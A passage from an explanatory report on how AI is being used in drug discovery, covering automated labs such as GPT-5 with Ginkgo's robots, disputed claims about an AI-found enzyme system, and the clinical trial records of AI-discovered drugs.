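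The most serious difficulty is that researchers can hardly ever measure *r*. They would have to give patients a representative sample of candidates, including those that failed earlier tests, which would be unethical and expensive. The model shows that drug development would be very sensitive to the quality of its tests, but not how much that quality has declined since 1950 or how much of Eroom's law the decline explains. Scannell and some of his co-authors have also had a business interest in the idea, having worked for companies that develop or evaluate such tests. Still, their argument doesn't depend on precise values, because at any *r* up to about 0.5, raising *r* by 0.1 helps at least as much as increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10,000.

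### Could AI improve the tests as well?

Researchers can raise *r* by combining tests whose errors differ. Suppose two tests each have an *r* of 0.5 and their errors are unrelated. The average of their scores has an *r* of 0.63, and the average of four such tests, 0.76. But if the four tests are so similar that their scores correlate with one another at 0.9, the average reaches only 0.52. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can make decisions worse if it mostly repeats the first and predicts patient outcomes poorly.

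AI could help by combining genetic data, images of tissue, cell experiments and patient records, which have different weaknesses. Scannell told Lubroth that he is most enthusiastic about companies that start with realistic biology or human data and then use AI to get more information from it. He named several such companies, three of which he advises, but cited no trial results for any of them.

AI could also help researchers choose better among existing tests. Scannell and colleagues describe a checklist that compares an animal model with the human disease in eight areas, including genetics, symptoms and response to known drugs. An expert would need several weeks to adapt the checklist to Alzheimer's disease, then another week or two to assess each rodent model. Much of this work is reading, which AI systems can do quickly. Companies seem to neglect such assessments. In a review of 28 documents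 that companies had prepared for doctors running Phase I trials, fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model.

Training an AI to predict patient benefit directly is harder, because it needs examples of drugs that succeeded and failed in people. An AI that learns only from mouse results can average out some of the noise, but it will also learn responses that occur in mice and not in patients. A virtual cell trained on cells in a dish would have the same problem. Researchers can check a new test by trying it on drugs whose effects in patients are already known. They can do this for high blood pressure, which has many effective drugs, but the diseases that most need better tests have few successful drugs to learn from.

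Companies also have less reason to pay for a better test than for a better molecule. A company can patent a molecule, but competitors can often learn from its trial results which target its test identified, and make their own drugs for that target. Gilead made so much money from its hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir that the price became a political controversy, but the replicon tests that made such drugs possible are much less well known. Scannell and colleagues suggest that companies working on the same disease should share the cost of developing better tests.

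## AI systems and robots in the wet lab

In some laboratories, robots now do most of the physical work and an AI system chooses the next test. This shortens the wait between experiments, but mixtures still need time to react and cells need time to grow.

### How an automated laboratory works

In February 2026, the AI company OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to Ginkgo's robots in Boston and asked it to lower the cost of *cell-free protein synthesis*. Biologists usually make a protein by putting its gene into living cells. In the cell-free method, they break cells open, collect the machinery that builds proteins, and mix this extract with DNA, amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The ingredients affect one another, so it is hard to predict which mixture will produce the most protein per dollar.

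Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe the loop:

1. GPT-5 designs a plate, a plastic tray with 384 small wells. It chooses 78 mixtures and assigns each one to four wells. The other wells hold samples for comparison.
2. A checking program rejects designs that the robots could not carry out, such as one that overfills the wells or calls for an ingredient the laboratory doesn't have.
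3. Other software turns the design into instructions for the robots, which fill the wells.
4. The plate sits in an incubator, usually for 20 hours, while the mixtures make protein.
5. An instrument measures how brightly each well glows. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contains more of it.
6. The results go back to GPT-5, which analyses them, writes notes on what might explain them, and designs the next plates.

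In many automated laboratories, a statistical model chooses the experiments, and users refit it to the data after each round. GPT-5 instead read the earlier results before designing new mixtures.

Smith and colleagues call their laboratory autonomous, but people did a good deal of the work.

| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the mixtures | GPT-5, from a list of ingredients that people supplied |
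| Writing the robots' protocols | Ginkgo's staff |
| Growing bacteria and making the extract | Ginkgo's staff |
| Preparing, loading and unloading materials | Ginkgo's staff |
| Filling, incubating and reading the plates | robots and instruments |
| Noticing that repeats disagreed | GPT-5, in its notes |
| Finding out why and changing the solutions | Ginkgo's staff |
| Repeating the best mixtures in larger tubes | Ginkgo's staff, by hand |

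The variation between repeats shows why a laboratory still needs experienced staff. On some early plates, the spread between wells with the same mixture was more than 40% of their average yield. At that level, GPT-5 would have had trouble telling whether a mixture was better or had scored well by chance. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids from forming. The spread on a typical plate then fell to 17%.

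The checking program kept most bad designs from reaching the robots. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as the experiment needed, because some would fail the check. Only two of the 480 plates in the main experiment had serious design faults. In one of them, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well received glucose and ribose but none of the other ingredients it had chosen, and no protein was produced.

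### What GPT-5 and the robots achieved

The loop tested nearly 30,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. By the team's count, the whole project covered about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a gram for a mixture that Olsen and colleagues published in 2025.

The cost per gram of protein fell for two reasons. Based on the published figures, a litre of the new mixture costs about $1,280, 23% less than the $1,676 for the old one. It also yields 27% more protein, 3.04 grams instead of 2.39. If only the cost per litre had fallen, a gram would still have cost about $537.

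Only about a sixth of the saving per litre came from ingredients that GPT-5 could vary. Extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the old mixture's cost, and Ginkgo's standard set-up fixed both at lower amounts than Olsen's team had used. But GPT-5's mixtures still had to make more protein from less of this expensive material, and they did.

It is also hard to tell how much of the higher yield came from GPT-5's choices. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the way they made the extract. For the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detail about each run, and Olsen's paper. The results then jumped, but because all these changes came together, nobody can say which mattered most. GPT-5 did show useful knowledge before it had access to Olsen's paper, when it suggested several of the ingredients that made Olsen's mixture cheap. The staff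 bought the suggested ingredients that they could find for sale.

Smith and colleagues did not report testing a conventional search program or a team of experts with the same robots, and either might have found equally good mixtures. They also took the $698 figure from Olsen's published results, so differences between the two laboratories may explain part of the gap. The study is strong evidence that a language model can run a long series of useful experiments, but much weaker evidence that it chooses them better than a search program or experts would.

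In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the team chose which to run. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores. In the next two rounds, the team picked at random from the designs that passed the check, and costs still fell. This bears on whether good judgement could replace some of the testing, because the scores evidently didn't predict which designs would work best, even for a mixture with no living cells.

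Results from the robots' plates also imperfectly predicted results in the tubes in which the team measured the final costs. The mixture that proved cheapest in tubes made 3.04 grams per litre there but only 0.29 in a small well, the lowest well yield of the six best mixtures that the team reported. Smith and colleagues think the wells let in less oxygen. A program that selected only the brightest wells could have rejected this mixture. The team avoided this by taking a varied group of good mixtures from the plates and testing them again.

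OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it optimised the process for a single protein and has yet to show that the results apply to others. In an early test, the team tried to make 12 other proteins with one of its best mixtures, with mixed results. A standard laboratory method detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### Which delays the robots remove

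OpenAI argues that the number of rounds researchers can complete limits progress in much of the life sciences, and that automated laboratories can remove this limit. Its own experiment suggests that they can remove part of it. If all the plates in each round had incubated at the same time, six incubations of 20 hours would have taken five days. The team spent the other six months or so preparing materials, waiting for machines and improving the process. Sometimes the laboratory was so busy that plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. The team also got faster with practice. The last three rounds took two months and used 238 plates, almost as many as the first three had used in four months.

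Automation can save less time in experiments on living cells. Following human cells through ten divisions takes about ten days, however quickly a robot handles the plates. Even the cell-free process started with living cells, because the staff had to grow bacteria overnight, and then in larger tanks, to make the extract.

The biotechnology company BigHat Biosciences used Anthropic's Claude with automated equipment to improve two antibody fragments. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*, BigHat made and tested about 1,010 versions in ten weeks, measuring how tightly they bound, how stable they were and whether they clumped. The best version of one fragment bound its cancer target more than ten times as tightly as the original and stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher. The best version of the other clumped more than 100 times more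 slowly. These properties suit an automated loop because laboratories can measure them without waiting for results from animals or patients, but they don't include most of what determines whether a molecule becomes a medicine.

### When the software misreads the result

A loop had already gone wrong at the measuring stage in 2023 at A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. A-Lab made inorganic powders, which need no cells. Computer calculations predicted which compounds would be stable, AI systems proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients. Software then compared each powder's X-ray pattern with the one predicted for the target compound. A-Lab's developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described them as new.

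A group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that many of the supposedly new compounds were known ones that the software had misidentified. The calculations gave each kind of atom its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in many real crystals two kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The known, disordered compound and the predicted, ordered one can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

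The robots quickly made real powders, but identifying them was the weak step, and a chemist would normally check this carefully. GPT-5's loop had an easier task because brightness is a fairly direct measure of how much fluorescent protein a well contains, and each plate included samples of known concentration for comparison. Few questions about living cells can be answered with such a simple measurement.

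### Six scientists and a cell therapy

Generate Biomedicines, a company that designs proteins with AI, has used agents on a problem in *CAR T-cell therapy*. In this treatment, doctors give a patient's immune cells the gene for a receptor that recognises cancer cells. The part of the receptor inside the cell, called the signalling domain, triggers the cell to attack. A shorter domain would leave room for extra genetic instructions that might help the therapy work against solid tumours.

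Generate Biomedicines (2026) reports that six of its scientists worked with AI agents for about six months and produced a signalling domain about 70% shorter than the standard design. Immune cells with the new domain killed tumour cells better in laboratory tests. TechRadar adds that the scientists used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, and that the cells made about ten times as many receptors and stayed active for longer. The scientists also got cells to make four different receptors from one dose of genetic material, which could help against tumours whose cells don't all carry the same marker.

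These were physical tests on living cells, so they are better evidence than a computer's score. But they measured the therapy, not the agents' contribution. Generate credits the agents along with its scientists and its own computational and laboratory methods, and it reported no comparison with a team working without agents. Six months may be fast for such a project, but the announcement doesn't include enough information to tell. The account also comes from Generate's report of its quarterly results to investors.

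In October 2026, Generate and Anthropic announced a formal collaboration to choose combinations of markers on early solid tumours that the immune cells could recognise. Even if these immune cells kill tumour cells in a dish, they may not reach a tumour in a patient, survive there or leave healthy tissue alone. Anthropic cautions that its work with drug developers is at an early stage and mostly preclinical, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic uses Claude to generate 35,000 antibody designs for food allergy treatment*.

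The project in that headline shows how quickly the number of candidates can shrink between the computer and the laboratory. Divergence Labs used Claude to design about 35,000 antibodies in a month for a treatment that must both bind to IgE, a molecule involved in allergies, and pull it off immune cells. The Tribune reports that the company identified three designs that could bind to IgE and 20 that could pull it off cells. Three of those 20 seemed to do so better than the standard medicine. The company still has to combine the two functions in one drug.

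### Can AI advice replace practice at the bench?

Ginkgo's and Generate's scientists already knew how to run experiments. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether AI could help people who didn't. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The novices then attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

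Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The result is no evidence that AI helped novices finish the whole sequence, but it can't rule out a useful effect, because a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

Results on individual tasks are slightly more informative, because many more people completed one task than completed them all. A later estimate, based on a statistical model of those results, suggests that AI help made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include no effect.

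Random assignment makes this trial better evidence of AI's effect than the company demonstrations, but the trial covered only novices using models that developers have since replaced. Experts might get more from the same models because they would know what to ask and could recognise a bad answer, and newer models might give better advice. But novices also have to handle small volumes accurately, keep samples clean and notice when something looks wrong, and people learn these skills mostly through practice rather than from a chatbot's descriptions.

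AI is much better at design than at wet-lab work. Anthropic claims in *Claude accelerates protein design* that Claude can design protein binders as well as leading human experts, or better. Someone still has to make and test the binders. Robots can take over the repetitive part of that work, but OpenAI says its own automated experiment depended on experienced operators for the practical details.

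### Who discovered the new enzyme system?

Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in 2026 and announced its first discovery that September. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) credits Claude with finding the system under only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The system centres on a *reverse transcriptase*, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

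The search was computational. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme. The agents narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20, and wrote a report on each of the 20, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*. Anthropic estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months.

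One agent noticed an unusual arrangement in viruses that infect bacteria. A row of short DNA repeats sat beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The bacterial defence system behind CRISPR gene editing has a similar row of repeats. Anthropic named the new system ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system.

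People did all the laboratory work. They built the system and found that it produces distinct short RNAs, which supports the idea that the repeats have a function, though Anthropic does not yet know what it is. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the finding preliminary, but he also told the UN Security Council that it might be a new mechanism for editing genes. Financial Express called ART a gene-editing tool in its headline, which goes well beyond the evidence. In remarks released by Anthropic, CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating. Anthropic published the results before other scientists had reviewed them.

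Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, doubts that Claude found the system independently. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that the finding matches work his team had been sharing with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022. More than a year before Anthropic's announcement, he says, his group identified the associated RNAs by analysing data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

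Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, which doesn't contradict Mestre, because his work was unpublished. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. These two statements do contradict his suspicion, but outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's training data to check.

Two groups that search the same public data for unusual enzymes may well find the same one, so the overlap alone doesn't prove that Claude used Mestre's drafts. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If Mestre's account is right, his group recognised at least part of the system before Claude did. That would weaken Anthropic's claim to a new discovery, but it would also make the pattern more likely to be real, provided that Claude's agents found it without his help.

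Claude's agents completed the search in 21 hours, much faster than a person could have, and produced a short list of things to test. Finding out what ART does will take more experiments, and Anthropic is looking for outside partners to help with them. The Insider reports that Anthropic is also studying whether AI could control the robots in the company's laboratory with little human help.

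## What AI-discovered drugs have done in clinical trials

By the end of 2023, companies that specialise in AI had put 75 drugs and vaccines into human trials. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, 67 of these were still in trials, mostly in Phase I or II. The success rates people quote therefore come from a few dozen results at most and depend on which drugs the researchers chose to count.

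### Which drugs count as AI-discovered

AI can choose a drug's target, design its molecule, or suggest a new disease for an existing drug. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes how often each happens among small drug companies. IQVIA, a health-data company, first checked that AI had played a part in each programme. In the largest group of programmes, AI designed a molecule, usually for a known target. In a smaller group it chose the target, and it did both in only a handful. Some companies used it to decide which disease or patients a molecule should treat.

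The table applies these distinctions to five drugs.

| Drug | Disease | What AI or computation contributed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | lung scarring | target and molecule | in Phase III |
| GB-0895 | severe asthma | molecule | in Phase III |
| Zasocitinib | psoriasis | molecule, largely through physical simulation | awaiting a US decision |
| REC-994 | malformed blood vessels in the brain | new use for an existing compound | stopped |
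| Baricitinib | Covid-19 | new use for an existing drug | approved in 2022 |

In early 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The FDA approved it for patients hospitalized with Covid-19 two years later. Baricitinib is therefore an approved AI-discovered drug if discovery includes finding new uses for existing drugs. Singh (2026) writes in *AI in drug discovery* that no AI-discovered drug had FDA approval as of December 2025, so the paper must be using a narrower definition.

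Zasocitinib is harder to classify as AI-discovered because Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with Schrödinger's physics-based software, whereas most AI models learn from examples. In *Evolving Drug Discovery*, Kazimi (2026), who runs Nimbus, thinks labels such as "AI-designed", "AI-enabled" and "computational" matter less than whether the tools help companies move the right molecules forward, and he doesn't settle whether zasocitinib counts. If it does, AI has helped invent a drug that is close to approval. Otherwise, the most advanced new molecules discovered with AI are still in Phase III.

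Some uses of AI in medicine fall outside all these groups. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, describe a Phase III trial in which Moderna and Merck use AI to choose tumour targets for each cancer patient. They regard this as making decisions for individual patients rather than developing drugs, but a broader definition of drug development could include it.

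### Phase I and Phase II results

Most later articles rely on a count by Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They searched the drug pipelines of more than 100 *AI-native* biotechnology companies (those built around AI). According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, they defined AI-discovered drugs broadly, including new small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines, as well as existing drugs with new uses and drugs for targets that AI had found.

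| Phase | Drugs with results | Successful | Success rate | 95% interval | Historical rate they compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 24 | 21 | 88% | 69–96% | 40–65% |
| II | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17–69% | about 40% |

The intervals, calculated here with the Wilson method, are the ranges of underlying success rates reasonably consistent with so few results. In Phase I, the whole interval is above the historical range, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The Phase II interval is so wide that AI-discovered drugs could be doing much worse or much better than average.

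*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a plausible reason for the contrast between Phase I and Phase II results. Phase I results depend mostly on the molecule, while Phase II results depend mostly on whether acting on the target helps patients. This pattern is what we would expect if AI had become good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but no better than people at choosing targets.

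The companies' choice of projects could also explain some of the Phase I advantage. Bender and his co-authors argue in their Perspective on AI's limited effect that most AI programmes use well-established biology and chemistry. Such drugs are less likely to cause unexpected harm, whether or not AI designed them. Existing drugs repurposed for new uses have an even bigger advantage because doctors have often already given them to people. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* reports that repurposed drugs made up most of the AI drugs in trials before 2020 but only about 15% by 2023. Drugs that had finished a phase by 2023 had usually started years earlier, so repurposed drugs were probably overrepresented among the successes.

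About half of the trials were for cancer, where drugs have historically had a lower chance of approval than average, which puts AI-discovered drugs at a disadvantage in comparisons with all drugs. A fair comparison would match each one with conventional drugs for the same disease, ideally with targets backed by equally good evidence.

Definitions of "success" also vary. Jayatunga and colleagues counted drugs that had completed a phase and judged whether the results were successful. Many historical rates instead measure how often companies move a drug into the next phase. These measures can differ a good deal, because a company may abandon a drug with good results when it runs out of money or a competitor gets ahead, and a small company with only one drug has a strong reason to continue after mediocre results.

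Roland's figures from IQVIA partly address this problem by comparing AI-enabled programmes with others at companies of similar size. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, well above the rate for the others. In Phase II, the two groups did about equally well. IQVIA had too few results to compare them in Phase III. Roland warns that there are few AI-enabled programmes and that industry-wide success rates have not changed.

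An average Phase II success rate can still mean that more drugs reach Phase III, if more pass Phase I. If 100 drugs enter Phase I, 52 pass, and 29% of those pass Phase II, 15 reach Phase III. If 75 pass Phase I and the Phase II rate stays the same, 22 reach Phase III. Roland notes that if AI had only helped weak drugs get through Phase I, the Phase II success rate should have fallen. But if companies got the higher Phase I rate by choosing familiar targets, some of the extra drugs will be the fifth or tenth for the same target, and the benefit to patients will grow less than the number of drugs.

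### How an average result became an advantage

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* described a Phase II success rate of 40% as ordinary. Later reports presented it as an improvement by comparing it with a different figure. *2026 Healthcare Outlook* (Wright, DeGagne and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment-data company PitchBook, first describes the 40% as in line with historical averages. Its forecast then treats the 40% as an improvement on 29%, the rate at which drugs moved from Phase II to Phase III between 2011 and 2020, according to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group.

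The choice of baseline affects their headline forecast, that AI could raise a drug's overall chance of approval from about 8% to 18%. They reached both numbers by multiplying the success rates of the separate stages:

52% × 29% × 58% × 91% = 7.9% without AI

80% × 40% × 60% × 92% = 17.7% with AI

If AI improved only Phase I, as the comparison with historical averages suggests, the second figure would be about 12%, which would still be a large improvement but not a doubling.

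BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* repeated the more favourable comparison, that 40% still beat the industry average of 29%, but mentioned that the 40% figure came from only ten trials.

A newer figure is higher. PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reports that 45% of drugs from AI-native companies advance from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry. Its summary describes the data as limited but doesn't give the number of drugs. One more success after the original four out of ten would be enough to produce the new rate, since five out of 11 is 45%. If the rate stayed at 45%, researchers would need results from about 31 drugs to reasonably rule out chance as the reason for the difference from 29%. They would also have to show that both percentages measured the same kind of success in similar drugs.

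### Rentosertib: a target and a molecule from AI

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most complete test so far because AI supplied both its target and its molecule. It is a pill for *idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but can't stop or reverse it.

Insilico Medicine says in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) that it used PandaOmics, a program that ranks possible targets, to pick TNIK, an enzyme with a role in both scarring and inflammation. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trials in China, says that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. The company then used another program, Chemistry42, to generate molecules to block TNIK. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the designers needed a molecule that would form hydrogen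 bonds with the enzyme's hinge, the strip that joins its two halves, and that had a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket.

Insilico's researchers report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they went from searching for a target to choosing a molecule for development in about 18 months. Singh puts the usual time at three to four years. The molecule reduced scarring in several organs in animals, and it was safe enough in a Phase I trial of 78 healthy people for development to continue. The programme had taken 30 months by the end of early human testing.

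The Phase IIa trial, an early and fairly small form of Phase II, enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Three groups of 18 patients each took a different dose of the drug and a fourth group of 17 took a placebo, all for 12 weeks alongside their usual medicines. The main endpoint was safety, measured as the share of patients who had at least one adverse event during treatment. The researchers also measured *forced vital capacity*, the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath.

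Two accounts of the lung results give different figures for the placebo group. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* covers the company's November 2024 release, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* covers the June 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper.

| Average change in lung capacity after 12 weeks | November 2024 release | Published paper (95% interval) |
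|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | +98.4 mL | +98.4 mL (10.9 to 185.9) |
| Placebo | −62.3 mL | −20.3 mL (−116.1 to 75.6) |
| Difference | 160.7 mL | 118.7 mL |

The gap between the drug and the placebo shrank by about a quarter, and neither account explains why. Researchers can get different averages from the same trial if they include slightly different patients or handle missing measurements differently. These choices can matter a lot in a group of 17 patients. A 42 mL change in the group's average corresponds to 714 mL in total, which a few unusual patients could produce.

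If we treat the two groups as independent, their published intervals imply a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −10 to 250 mL, so the drug could have a large benefit or, at the edge of the interval, none. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three, which was probably partly luck.

The drug's safety was less clear than the announcements suggested. Adverse events were about equally common with the drug and the placebo, and Insilico called the drug safe and well tolerated. But seven of the 18 patients on the top dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Chance could easily produce that difference in such small groups. Still, serious adverse events were most common at the top dose, which also had the best lung results, and liver toxicity was one of the most common reasons patients stopped treatment. Patients on the top dose reported less trouble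 with coughing, but the researchers called the quality-of-life results "largely inconclusive".

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a Phase III trial. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and should run until the end of 2029. Its main endpoint is the decline in lung capacity, so it will directly test the possible benefit seen in the smaller trial. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III if all goes well.

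The company took 22 months to get from its Phase IIa announcement to the first Phase III patient, longer than it had taken to find the target and the molecule.

### Zasocitinib and GB-0895: better molecules for known targets

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on signals between immune cells. Takeda, the Japanese company that bought the drug from Nimbus, announced in December 2025 that it had worked better than a placebo in two Phase III trials in psoriasis. The FDA's decision is pending. The drug has gone further than any other new molecule in the table, and it is a clear success for physics-based design in large trials.

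Nimbus's TYK2 drug is much weaker evidence that computers can choose targets. Another company's TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, had been on the market for psoriasis since 2022, so doctors already knew that blocking the enzyme helps patients. Nimbus used its programs for the narrower problem of finding a molecule that blocks TYK2 strongly without blocking similar enzymes.

GB-0895 also has a familiar target. It is an antibody that blocks TSLP, a protein that the airway lining releases and that drives inflammation in asthma. Doctors already treat severe asthma with another TSLP antibody, tezepelumab, which patients take every four weeks. Generate Biomedicines used AI to engineer GB-0895 so that patients would need it only twice a year.

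Phase I results make that schedule plausible. A single dose lowered markers of inflammation for at least six months. The body took about 98 days to clear half of the drug, so about 28% of a dose would remain after 26 weeks. But lower markers may not mean fewer asthma attacks. Two Phase III trials now under way are testing whether 300 mg every 26 weeks reduces attacks over a year.

If these trials succeed, patients could have two doses a year instead of 13, which would be useful even if the drug worked no better than tezepelumab. Success would also support the idea that AI has so far contributed mainly by designing better molecules for diseases that researchers already understand fairly well.

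### Drugs that failed

We can learn from the failures only if we know whether the molecule, the target, a safety problem or a business decision caused each one. The table gives the most likely cause for five drugs, but companies rarely publish enough to be certain.

| Drug and developer | What AI or computation contributed | What happened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | target | did not relieve eczema in Phase II | target |
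| DSP-1181, Exscientia | molecule | stopped after Phase I despite good safety results | unclear, possibly business |
| EXS-21546, Exscientia | molecule | stopped after a competitor's disappointing results | target, then business |
| REC-994, Recursion | new use for an existing compound | safe in Phase II, with little evidence of benefit | target |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | molecule, through physical simulation | stopped in Phase I after two deaths | safety |

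BenevolentAI used its software to choose the target for BEN-2293, a skin cream. In 2023 the company announced that the cream was safe but had not reduced patients' itching or inflammation. *AI in Drug Discovery* notes that the company then cut a large part of its workforce. The result suggests a poor target, but the table's label could be wrong. If too little of the drug got through the skin, the trial failed because of the molecule or the cream's formula, and the target might still be good.

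Work on Exscientia's two drugs stopped before trials could show clearly whether they worked. DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, attracted attention because Exscientia and its partner had designed it unusually fast. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that this speed did not ensure progress, and that companies often drop such drugs for reasons that have little to do with the molecule. EXS-21546, a cancer drug, blocks a receptor called A2A, and a competitor's results suggested that blocking A2A had limited benefit. Exscientia's molecule may have been excellent, but the company had little reason to pay for a trial that would probably show the same thing.

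Recursion photographs cells through microscopes and uses AI to look for compounds that make diseased cells look healthy. It chose REC-994 to treat clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that a mid-stage trial in 2024 found the drug safe but gave little evidence that it worked. Recursion dropped it the following year, after longer follow-up did not confirm early hints of an effect. The choice of proxy may explain the failure, since a compound that makes cells in a dish look healthier may not shrink a lesion in a person's brain.

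Schrödinger tested SGR-2921 in people with acute myeloid leukaemia that had returned or resisted treatment. In August 2025 the company ended the programme after two patients died and it concluded that the drug had contributed to their deaths. The deaths don't show whether the danger came from this particular molecule or from blocking the protein it targets. Schrödinger's software helped to design both SGR-2921 and zasocitinib, which succeeded in Phase III.

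This list leaves out other disappointments. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) mentions a drug that Verge Genomics identified with AI for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The drug never got beyond an early trial. Singh quotes Brendan Frey, founder of the AI drug company Deep Genomics, as saying of the past decade that "we've just seen failure after failure".

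But about 90% of all drugs that enter human trials fail, so even an excellent AI company would have more failures than successes. The causes of the failures are more useful to know than how many there were. In three of the five cases, the most likely problem is that acting on the target didn't help patients enough, which is consistent with average Phase II results. Five well-known cases aren't a representative sample, though, and journalists write more about a drug's failure when investors had expected a breakthrough.

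### Trials of drugs designed with older AI

Phases I and II together last about five years on average, so most drugs that finished Phase II in 2026 were designed in about 2020 or earlier. Their designers could not have used AlphaFold 3 or the antibody models of 2025. Bender's Perspective calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", but that judgment applies to an earlier generation of software. The new models may be much better, but Phase II results for many of the drugs designed with them won't be available until the 2030s.

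Supporters of AI can make this argument for as long as AI improves faster than trials finish. A better test is which failures the new software could prevent. Better tools for designing binders should prevent some failures caused by a poor molecule, but not those caused by the wrong target. At a Shanghai conference in 2026, the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but "we don't have good computer models for patients", according to City News Service.

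The small number of results will also limit what researchers can conclude over the next few years. If the usual Phase II success rate is 29% and AI doubled it to 58%, researchers would need results from about 20 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant improvement. If AI raised the rate only to 40%, they would need about 140. The ten drugs in Jayatunga and colleagues' count are too few to reliably detect either improvement. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, accepts that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, and says the main reason is that too few have completed late-stage development.

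Drug companies' contracts suggest that buyers are uncertain too. Singh reports that in several partnerships announced in 2025 at more than $5 billion, drug companies paid only 2% of that amount upfront. The AI companies receive the rest only if their drugs pass a series of tests and then sell. According to Ren, a company buying a finished candidate judges it by how well it works and how safe it is, regardless of whether AI or people made it.

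The evidence for faster early research is stronger, though most of it comes from the companies themselves. BioSpace cites a survey report in which Insilico took 12 to 18 months to reach a preclinical candidate across 22 projects, compared with a typical two and a half to four years. This hasn't made drug development as a whole faster. Roland reports that total development time grew in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade, because trials took longer, partly due to slow enrolment, and companies left longer gaps between them.

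## Whether better AI could shorten experiments and trials

People who expect AI to speed up medicine argue that the length of an experiment or trial depends partly on which experiments researchers choose, which tools they have and what rules they follow. They think much more capable AI systems could change all three.

### More discoveries like CRISPR

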